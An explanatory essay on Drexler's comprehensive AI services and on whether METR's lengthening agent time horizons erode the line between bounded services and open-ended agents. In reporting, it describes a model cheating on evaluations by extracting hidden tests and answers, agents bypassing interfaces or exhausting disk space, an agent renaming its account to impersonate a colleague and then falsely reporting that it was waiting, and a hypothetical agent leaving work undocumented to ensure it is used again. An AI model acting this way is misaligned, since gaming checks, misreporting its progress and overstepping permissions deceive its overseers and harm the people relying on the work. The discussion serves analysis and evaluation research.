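# Lengthening AI task horizons and whether the limits of a bounded service are a matter of degree

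## What a bounded service is

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of advanced AI that Eric Drexler set out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. Drexler proposed that general AI capability could come from a large and growing collection of services, so no single system would have to be able to do everything. Each service performs some kind of task, such as translating text, recognising speech or designing an aircraft part. Developing new services is itself one of the services, so the collection can keep extending itself to whatever people ask for.

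Drexler was arguing against an older picture in which a very capable AI is an agent, a single system with goals that makes plans and acts in the world to achieve them. The usual term for human-level AI of broad ability, artificial general intelligence (AGI), tends to suggest such an agent. In a talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) explained that "comprehensive" in CAIS takes the place of "general" in AGI, and that he wanted a new term because people who say AGI mean an AGI agent. CAIS can include agents, but only as products that developers may or may not choose to build.

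### The definition and the translation example

Drexler writes that services typically aim to deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". In the talk, he described this more loosely as an AI system doing roughly what someone supposedly wants, within limits of time and resources.

Drexler's favourite example is machine translation. A translator takes text in one language and returns text in another, which a programmer would write as a function of type string → string. He calls this a bounded, episodic task, meaning that each job has its own beginning and end and the system has no stake in the next one. A good translator of chemistry textbooks has to understand chemistry, and a good translator of novels has to understand people, so Drexler supposes that his translator has superhuman knowledge of both. Its goal is still to translate the sentence at hand, and the scope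 of that task does not grow with the intelligence applied to it. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the report gives the example of a superintelligent Google Translate, which might handle multilingual puns but would still be a translation app.

Translation is an easy case, though, because its output is text, anyone can see when it is finished, and nothing else changes until someone reads the result. Drexler expects many other tasks to follow the same basic model, but he calls the range of tasks that would do so naturally "an open question".

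### Three limits that can come apart

The definition contains three limits. The limit on results fixes what the system has to deliver, and so what counts as finished. The limit on resources covers the computing power, money, data and other people's machines that it may use or access. The limit on time is a deadline. A translation system meets all three, so they are easy to mistake for a single property.

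A system can have a deadline and no other limit. One of Drexler's examples of danger is an AI trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with a numerical reward) that has read and write access to the internet and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. He suggests it might bet against a company's shares, then raise the value of the bet by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. A rule that the system must stop after ten minutes would limit its time but not what it may act on, and ten minutes may be enough to do the damage.

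The reverse case is a program that searches for a proof of one stated theorem on a computer with no network connection. It may run for an afternoon or a year, but it uses only that machine, and its result is a proof that a checker will accept or reject. Few people would call this an open-ended agent, however long it ran, and Drexler lists theorem provers among the systems that are not agents in any conventional sense.

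A narrow result does not imply the other limits either. Drexler recalls that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told him around 1990 that a system with the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess could pursue it by converting everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Fixing a system's resources also does not limit the result it pursues. The developers of the chatbot XiaoIce trained it partly to maximise the length of its conversations, an aim that has no point of completion even on a very small computer.

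Elsewhere in the report Drexler sorts the limits a little differently. Optimisation makes a system safer, he argues, when its objective is bounded in space, time and scope and when the objective also charges the system for the resources it uses and for side effects that people would care about. In symbols, which are not his, the system would maximise

V(result) − a × (resources used) − b × (side effects),

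where V counts only outcomes inside the task's bounds and a and b set how heavily the charges weigh. Effects that are remote or far in the future add nothing to V, so the system gets no credit for bringing them about. Stronger optimisation then shrinks the system's footprint, because waste lowers the score.

A charge limits a system differently from a deadline or a spending cap. A cap prevents the system from spending another dollar, while a charge only discourages it, so the system will still spend the dollar if V is large enough or a is too small. "Bounded resources" can therefore mean either a fixed limit or a charge for use, and Drexler uses the idea in both senses.

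### How much of the world's work is bounded

CAIS is an ambitious proposal because it covers much more than translation and similar tasks. Drexler holds that nearly every practical task is or can be "directly and naturally bounded in scope and duration".

One obvious objection is that somebody has to keep a translation business running after each translation ends. Drexler replies that running a service also divides into tasks: consulting users about what they want, choosing and configuring systems, supplying them with resources, monitoring quality, pooling data, and upgrading. He writes that each of these is also bounded in scope and duration. The same applies to development. Designing an AI system for a given task, with given machine resources and in an acceptably short time, is a bounded task. So is designing the system that does the designing, and so on at each higher level.

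The argument is, as he says, a "brief sketch". He lists cases and then challenges the reader to name a bounded human goal that some other arrangement would serve better. The argument relies heavily on the words "or can be". Designers could plausibly cut any job into finite pieces, but the sketch does not address whether they will. Monitoring is a fairly good example of this gap. Checking last week's logs is a task with an end, but keeping watch over a deployed system has no end unless someone divides the watch into shifts and decides each time whether to begin another. The limit then depends on the schedule and whoever keeps it, and nobody can tell from a single shift whether the watch will ever stop.

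Drexler is also less sweeping elsewhere in the report. He grants that human-like tasks in natural environments are often ill-defined and open-ended. He wants researchers to learn how to use agents safely on "less well-bounded tasks", and to map the boundaries beyond which some combinations of task and agent design produce the classic dangers. In asking for this map, he assumes that such boundaries exist and that nobody had yet located them.

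Where Drexler defines and defends the limits of a bounded service, he names no number of hours or dollars at which a service stops being one. He uses a relative standard instead, that work should finish without "undue cost or delay". A year would be far too long to spend translating a menu but reasonable for developing a drug. By this standard a very long task can still be a bounded service, so an increase in the length of tasks could not refute the definition on its own. But the standard also gives little guidance to someone who has to classify a particular system.

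One of the report's headings describes the scope of a system's information and competences as "fuzzy, yet bounded", which suggests that a limit can be vague and still work. Drexler was writing there about what a system knows and can do, not about its task. He reasoned that even an opaque neural network will not output information it never received. For example, nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that contained no language. He also argued that a vision system would not turn out to prove theorems. That second claim has aged badly, since a single AI model can now interpret images, translate and attempt proofs. The idea that a vague limit can still work holds up better, and it also applies to tasks. Drexler points out that nobody who builds a translation system writes down a formal definition of translation. The training data, the objective and the resource constraints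 define the task well enough.

### The open-ended agent

The opposite of a bounded service is an agent with an open-ended goal, which has no set end and no set limit on scope or resources. Drexler describes such goals as having indefinite scope and concerning the indefinite future. The money-maximiser without its ten-minute rule is the clearest example, because no sum of money would complete its task. The limits on services were supposed to make AI safer because a system with nothing to gain beyond its task has no use for extra resources, influence or its own survival.

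A service can therefore also be an agent, although the debate over CAIS can make the two sound like opposites. When a member of the London audience asked at what point services with increasingly high-level goals become agents, Drexler answered that many services already are. He said the word has no sharp definition, but he would use it for a system that is best thought of as directed toward goals, does some planning and interacts with the world, such as a self-driving car. He described a spectrum from there up to systems with far greater ability to plan and act, and argued that even battlefield systems on that spectrum could pursue bounded tasks with bounded goals. He thus treated agency as a matter of degree, but did not say whether boundedness is too.

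### What changed with language models

The report came out a month before OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, which is a system trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Drexler had pictured specialised systems providing specialised services. Instead, one general technology emerged that could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. In 2023 he judged that his model still fitted, since people adapt these systems to focused roles, but he conceded that general agents now looked easier to achieve than he had thought.

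This is partly because of how agents are built. A language model by itself takes in text, produces text and stops, much like the translator. To turn it into an agent, developers put it inside a harness (also called a scaffold), software that gives the model tools, a memory and a loop to act in. The model writes a command, the harness carries it out and feeds back the result, and the model writes the next command. The loop has no natural last step, and it ends when the model signals that the work is finished or the harness enforces a limit. The same model can therefore sit inside a tightly bounded service or an agent with no set end. For language models, then, most of the limits in Drexler's definition have to come from the harness and the instructions.

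Drexler's own 2023 proposal, the open agency model, treats roles similarly. Some models generate competing plans, others criticise them, people use the criticism to choose a plan, and task-focused agents carry it out under schedules, budgets and rules of accountability. He contrasted this with a "unitary agent" that plans and acts on its own. He wrote that open-ended goals may lead such an agent to plan secretly for power, whereas "bounded tasks include time and budget constraints". He added that the model describes roles without limiting how capable the system in any role may be. He had no objection to using a unitary agent for narrow jobs such as driving or board games.

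A commenter in the discussion of *The open agency model* called the contrast a straw man because a developer can also give a unitary agent a deadline and a budget. That seems right, since a deadline is part of an assignment, and any sort of system can receive an assignment. When the roles are divided, however, someone other than the agent sets the budget and checks how it is used.

Drexler develops the idea further in his online essay series *AI Prospects*, particularly in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), which he heavily revised and renamed *The Resource Frame* (2026) two months later. He argues that evolution selected whole organisms for survival, so everything in an animal serves its persistence, whereas AI developers select model parameters and designs for performance on tasks, not for the system's own persistence. By default, this produces what he calls responsive agency,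 in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a prompt or a role. He expects this to remain workable at every scale, up to "civilizational megaprojects".

The old title overstated the argument, and Drexler himself has said that it drops important qualifiers. The revision adds a list of claims he does not make, including that AI systems cannot behave in goal-directed ways. He writes that they can and do. In both versions he names several ways self-preserving behaviour could still arise, including training on human examples and design choices that keep a goal in place over time. Such design choices matter for long tasks, where a harness often has to keep a goal in place. Drexler thinks complex work will make lasting memory and accumulated skill valuable, but denies that it requires a lasting "self" with an interest in its own continuation.

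The limits have also changed slightly since 2019. In the 2026 version, the systems that act have scopes "bounded in authority and resources, not capability". Authority, meaning what a system has permission to do, is now more explicit, and the phrase no longer mentions time. Time still appears as a deadline in Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on the series, where he writes that "completing an assignment on time and budget isn't an open-ended objective". In the same essay, he agrees that systems which persistently pursue unbounded goals would tend to gather resources and protect themselves. He thinks whether anyone builds such systems depends on design choices and on how people structure the tasks.

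Drexler says his opponents must show that dangerous autonomy emerges in all sufficiently capable AI, while he needs only to show that some designs avoid it. If that is the dispute, his side is easier to defend. But showing that safe designs exist does not establish whether a particular agent that has been working for days is one of them.

*Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues the contrary view, that skill at long tasks tends to come with wanting things. One participant in the discussion objected that a person can devise a plan to destroy the world without wanting to carry it out. Another replied that the question was whether anyone could do it without wanting anything at all. The disagreement was fairly abstract when AI systems did jobs that took a person a few minutes, but they now complete some that would take a skilled person many hours. A month-long assignment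 with a proportionate budget and discretion over the details would still satisfy Drexler's definition. If tasks keep getting longer, does "bounded" still separate a service from an open-ended agent, or does it only mean that the end is further away?

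## How time horizons are measured and how fast they have grown

Most of the evidence that AI agents can complete longer tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon. METR thought task length would be a useful measure because agents often seemed to have the knowledge for each step of a task but struggled to string many steps together. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person with little prior context needs to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success falls to a stated rate, usually 50%.

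### From tasks to a curve

The current task set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from looking up a fact to jobs that take about 30 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score the results. Each should also be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could solve them at the same time. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

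METR hires professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. A task typically gets about four human attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human timing and used an expert's figure instead.

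An agent then attempts each task in six independent runs inside a harness. Each run has a limit on time and on tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. METR checks the runs for cheating, both automatically and by hand, and human reviewers decide whether to change any scores.

The test therefore includes all three of Drexler's limits. The scoring program fixes what counts as a result, the token allowance limits one important resource, and each run has a deadline. A rising time horizon is good evidence that agents can finish longer bounded tasks, but it is not direct evidence about agents with open-ended goals, because none of these tasks gives an agent such a goal.

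The next step is to fit a curve to each agent's successes and failures. METR uses a logistic curve, which starts near certain success on very short tasks and falls towards certain failure on very long ones:

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here S(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or one half. The odds of failure are (t/h)^b, so each doubling of the human time multiplies them by 2^b. METR fits success against the logarithm of human time, so the step from one minute to two minutes counts as much as the step from one hour to two hours.

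One example is Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took its values from METR's data file in October 2026, lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for the model. At 80% success the odds of failure are one to four, so (70/720)^b = 1/4, and b is about 0.6. For a one-hour task, the odds of failure are (1/12)^0.6, or about 0.23, and the predicted chance of success is 1/1.23, or 81%. For a 48-hour task, the same calculation gives 30%. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.5.

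This curve is fairly shallow, so the time horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. For someone who needs an agent to succeed four times in five, Opus 4.6 is suited to tasks of about an hour, not half a day. Taken literally, the formula would put its 99% horizon at roughly 20 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

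A 50% horizon can also reflect consistent success on some tasks of that length and consistent failure on others, rather than even odds on each. METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5, an OpenAI model, at 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across many models. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Human completion time evidently captures only part of what makes a task hard for an agent.

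### From minutes to many hours

In January 2026, METR (2026) moved from a set of 170 tasks to the present 228 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. It corrected a mistake in its curve fitting on 3 March, so values published before and after that date are not quite comparable. The table combines METR's January values with the later ones that Metavert lists, and ends with METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

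| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours | before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours | before |
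| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | after |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours | after |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours | after |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours | after |

The mistake concerned regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following random noise too closely. A forum commenter, tdko, reported that the fix lowered the 50% horizons of some recent models by 10 to 20% and raised their 80% horizons a little. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 14.5 hours to 12. That change is noticeable for one model but small compared with the growth in the table, which is more than 250-fold in about three years.

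The change of tasks mattered more for some models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes on the old set to 214 on the new one. METR's figure of 2 hours and 17 minutes matches the older estimate. The confidence intervals are also wide. METR computes them by repeatedly resampling its tasks and runs at random and refitting the curve. The interval for Opus 4.6 extends just low enough to include the central estimate for GPT-5.2, which came out two months earlier.

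The size of an improvement can also depend on the success rate used to measure it. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of about 2.4, but the 80% horizon grew by a factor of only about 1.4, from 49 to 70 minutes. Opus 4.6 may have improved more on long tasks than in reliability, or the difference may be noise. Nguyen and Fithian, following earlier work for METR, found that curves with one shared steepness for all models generally predicted held-out results better than curves with a separate steepness for each. With a shared steepness, the 50% and 80% horizons always grow by the same factor.

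### Why the doubling times differ

METR summarises the growth as a doubling time, and its own figures run from 89 days to about seven months. The starting year accounts for most of the spread, and the set of tasks for the rest:

| Trend starts in | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Progress was slower before 2024, so a line through all the models since 2019 averages a slow period with a fast one. In the top row, the two sets of tasks agree partly because METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and used their old values in both trends. From 2023 on, growth looks faster on the new tasks because they lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly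 different range of difficulty and considers the new set an improvement overall.

Extending the trend makes these differences large. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours requires about 3.4 doublings, which would take ten months at the fastest rate and 22 at the slowest. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January release, put the recent pace at about tenfold a year, against roughly threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It argued that the recent speed came from companies expanding reinforcement learning, and that they could not keep expanding it at that rate once it took up a large share of their computing budget.

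The doubling time nevertheless seems more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't affect the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would affect it, and ErnestScribbler names one he could not test for. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the human times for those tasks would be too short relative to the rest.

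Ramez Naam objects more broadly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares the trend with data on how AI performs inside the companies that build it. He puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Extending METR's trend gives estimates 41 and 33 times higher. Part of the gap comes from how the horizon is defined, because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows the field may need only a tenth as long. Correcting for this would still leave a gap of three to four times.

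Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend implied. This is harder to interpret because researchers may delegate harder or vaguer work as models improve, which would hold down the success rate. But METR had already found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work. The growth rate is therefore well supported for clean software tasks but much less certain for work in general.

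### The top of the ruler

Even for clean tasks, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with Time Horizon 1.1, in which only 5 of the 228 tasks run 16 hours or longer. To locate a 50% horizon directly, METR needs both tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. When the model completes nearly everything, the curve crosses 50% at a length where there are hardly any tasks, and small changes in the results can move the crossing by many hours. The interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for Claude Mythos Preview reflects this.

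METR anticipated this problem. Its January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But people had completed and timed only 5 of those 31 tasks, so the lengths of the rest were estimates. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), even the enlarged set was nearly saturated. The method is hard to extend to longer tasks, since timing four people on a single 40-hour task takes about a month of skilled labour before any agent is tested.

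When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

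METR estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. That gap is more than four and a half doublings, or over a year of progress even at the fastest doubling time in the table.

Which value is right depends on what counts as the task, so better statistics cannot settle it. The model completed the task if it only had to produce output that passes the tests, but not if the rules about method were part of the task. The second reading is more natural for a bounded service, since a client who sets limits wants the work done within them. That makes the lowest of the three figures the most relevant, though it comes from tests with few tasks of that length. METR adds that the wording of its prompts can affect how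 often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed trait of the model.

### Whether this is one smooth scale

METR's chart plots time horizons on a logarithmic axis, where they rise along a fairly straight line. This can be read as steady growth in one quantity, with a month-long task just further along the same line. Nguyen and Fithian tested an assumption behind this reading, that every tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI.

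Nguyen and Fithian refitted the results of 26 models on all 228 tasks. In METR's method, the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve that may flatten or steepen but never rise. They also estimated a separate difficulty for each task from which models solved it. As a check, they repeatedly fitted the curves on some families of related tasks and predicted success on the others. Their curves beat the straight line on all 12 of their measures of accuracy, although many of the differences for individual models were too small to be sure of.

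The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, and close to a straight line elsewhere. A 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for the models than a 2-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. Part of the apparent leap of the GPT-4 era came from models crossing this flat stretch. For the strongest models the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the finding barely changes the most recent horizons.

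Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth as an empirical pattern, but they show that equal distances on the chart need not be equal gains in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, makes the same point about every measure of AI progress. He argues that no AI measure has a unit like the degree Celsius, which is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer. If he is right, a straight line on METR's chart cannot establish that ability itself grows smoothly, nor could a bend establish that it had stalled.

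Services and agents can still lie on a single scale of task length, even if difficulty rises unevenly along it. The curve flattens over one stretch, but longer tasks remain at least as difficult on average. These data don't suggest a length at which services give way to agents. However, the analysis was poorly suited to finding one, because METR's logistic curve and the flexible curve are both smooth by construction and would have shown a sudden break as a steep slope. The data also stop at about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the pattern would continue for longer tasks.

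METR has since added new tests. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented tests of public models on work relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes the additions as more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Citing *The Information*, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about a working week and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and rounded, but they fit the earlier trend since 2024.

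The models did worse where the work called for judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR had already used an argument-rating test in September, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release on only five tasks (METR, 2026). One of the five was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly.

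Designing an evaluation still has an end, since the agent hands in a design and somebody judges it, but a program can't check the result. An agent may thus manage a week of well-specified programming and fail at a much shorter job whose standard of success is harder to state. If tasks were ranked only by how long they take humans, the programming would count as harder.

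## Task length, running time and time without supervision

When people call an agent's task long, they may mean human time, running time, the unsupervised interval or the planning horizon. Running time is the clock time the agent spends on the task. The unsupervised interval is how long the agent works between one human check or instruction and the next. The planning horizon is how far into the future outcomes still affect what the agent chooses to do now.

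Suppose a clinic asks an agent to move its patient records from an old database to a new one. A skilled newcomer would need 20 hours, which is the task's human time. The agent's running time is three hours. After 50 minutes it asks a manager what to do about duplicate records, then works without another check until it finishes, so its longest unsupervised interval is two hours and ten minutes. Its planning horizon depends on which outcomes influence its choices. If only the state of the records at handover influences them, the planning horizon is three hours at most. If the agent leaves one step undocumented so that the clinic will have to use the agent again next year, the planning horizon is about a year, although the other three lengths are the same.

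The lengths also change for different reasons. Faster computers cut the running time but not the time a human would need for the task. A manager who insists on approving every command cuts the unsupervised interval to a minute or less. Neither change need affect the planning horizon, which matters most for Drexler's contrast. He wanted services whose objectives give no credit for effects far in the future, so an agent that works for three hours but plans for next year would not qualify. The planning horizon is also the hardest of the four to observe. A stopwatch can measure the other three, but a log of times would look the same whether or not the agent had left out a step on purpose.

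### What a month-long time horizon would mean

METR measures time horizons in human time. It says that a horizon reflects how difficult a task is, not how long agents can act autonomously. METR (2026) repeated the correction in a January note on misreadings of its work, describing the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. Labour is serial when each step has to wait for the one before.

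METR finds that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look up less and often write code in one go where a person would revise it repeatedly. METR does not publish the agents' running times, which vary widely with the harness and the company hosting the model.

Running time can also fall while human time stays the same. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, is a benchmark of 108 everyday and professional jobs that an agent carries out on a desktop computer. The median job takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra spent roughly 40 minutes per job on a subset of these, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol spent roughly 75 minutes and scored lower. The times come from a simulation, and the scores include partial credit for unfinished jobs. Even so, if running time measured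 autonomy, Astra would be the less autonomous model.

If METR reported a 50% horizon of a working month, or 167 hours, an agent five times as fast as a person would need about 33 hours for a task of that length. The task would still be bounded, with instructions written in advance and a program to score the result, so the trend alone cannot show that services are turning into open-ended agents. METR warns that most jobs differ from these tasks because they tend to involve other people and lack a measure of success that a program could compute. The trend also doesn't show an agent's planning horizon. An agent can repair a large program by fixing whichever test fails next, which takes a good memory of the earlier repairs but little foresight.

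In *Work Agents*, a survey of agents that do digital work, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) distinguish "work persistence" from "work openness". Persistence is whether a responsibility ends when the agent delivers its result or continues through later stages and events. Repairing a software fault ends at delivery, even after a long series of dependent steps, but responsibility for an expense claim that takes five minutes to fill in can last for weeks while other people approve it. Openness is how much the agent has to find out for itself before and during the work. A task with high openness can still have a definite end, since an agent may have to discover nearly everything about a job that ends with a single report. Even for ongoing responsibilities, Xu and colleagues expect the assignment to name an agreed interval and the criteria for closing or renewing it.

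### What longer tasks usually bring with them

The best reply is that a longer task usually needs more subgoals, more resources and more discretion. An agent asked to correct one patient's date of birth has almost nothing to decide, but if it is asked to move the clinic's whole database, it has to obtain passwords, find storage for a backup, choose its tools and decide which damaged records to repair. The clinic will not have settled all of this beforehand, because writing such complete instructions would mean doing much of the work. On this view, each extra hour a task would take a person tends to bring a service somewhat closer to being an open-ended agent, though length does not define such an agent.

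The computer-use results support part of this. XLANG Lab grouped its jobs by how long they take people and counted the agents' steps. Agents averaged 150 steps or fewer on 21% of the jobs that people finish in under 30 minutes, but on none of the jobs that take people more than two hours. The share that took between 301 and 450 steps was 19% for the shorter jobs and 43% for the longer ones.

XLANG Lab also found that agents sometimes used their discretion poorly. One agent that was mixing audio noticed that the computer had only about 398 megabytes of disk space left, but it still downloaded 372 megabytes of files, which filled the disk. In about a third of 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agents bypassed the interface that a user would see, often after meeting an obstacle. A longer job is likely to contain more obstacles, so it probably gives an agent more occasions to choose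 its own way around them.

Length is therefore a reasonable warning sign, but subgoals, spending and discretion can all grow within limits someone has set. The clinic can raise its agent's disk allowance for the migration without removing the limit.

### Required and realised length

Counting steps can also overstate a task's length. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the length a task requires from the length a particular run reaches. Repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty, so a long run is often a sign of error.

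Their main example is an agent in a simulated software company. It had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. The agent, logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 98 actions and 22 minutes with nothing copied. The agent's only effects outside itself were renaming the account and messaging the wrong person.

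Wang and colleagues argue that those two changes are what matter, and that no single count of steps defines a long task. Benchmarks test different kinds of length. Runs of a simulated vending business can exceed 20 million tokens of fairly simple decisions, whereas RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, sets clock-time limits of up to eight hours. Wang and colleagues reserve the term "long-horizon" for tasks whose outcome depends on remembering what has happened, keeping dependent steps consistent or recovering from errors over repeated interactions.

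The run also broke a limit that has nothing to do with length. Wang and colleagues specify a task by its intended outcome, the conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the agent may take and the budget it may use. The agent changed the user directory, which was not a permitted action. A shorter deadline would have reduced the waiting, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

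Errors like this can go unnoticed for most of a run. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between an error occurring and becoming visible was 67% of the run. In 72% of the failures, the record already contained evidence against the error, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so we can't use it to estimate how often agents go wrong. But the long gaps are a reason to measure how long agents run without supervision separately from total running time. An early mistake has much less time to spread in an eight-hour run that is checked every half hour than in one checked only at the end.

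### How long agents work alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives direct figures from millions of real interactions, some from customers' own systems and some from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. On customers' systems, Anthropic could examine only individual tool calls, such as running a command or sending a message. In Claude Code it could follow whole sessions, so it timed each turn from the moment Claude started working until Claude finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

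The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, which Anthropic attributes partly to a doubling of the number of users and partly to people returning from holiday to more tightly defined work. The rise had been smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that more capable models were not the only cause, and suggests that experienced users were coming to trust the agent with more ambitious jobs.

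Anthropic compares the longest turns, then at about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. It suggests that people give models less latitude than the models could handle, but warns that the figures are not directly comparable, since the first measures how long the model runs and the second how long a person would take. The warning deserves more weight than the comparison, because an agent seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so some of those turns may have been five-hour tasks. Anthropic's better evidence comes from its own staff. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

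Users may still be watching Claude work during a long turn. New users let Claude act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session users do so more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

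The data from customers' systems fit the idea that AI is given more discretion on harder work. People had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

The agent's behaviour also affects how long it works alone. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments. OpenAI describes Astra as able to ask a question without stopping, carrying on with any work that does not depend on the answer.

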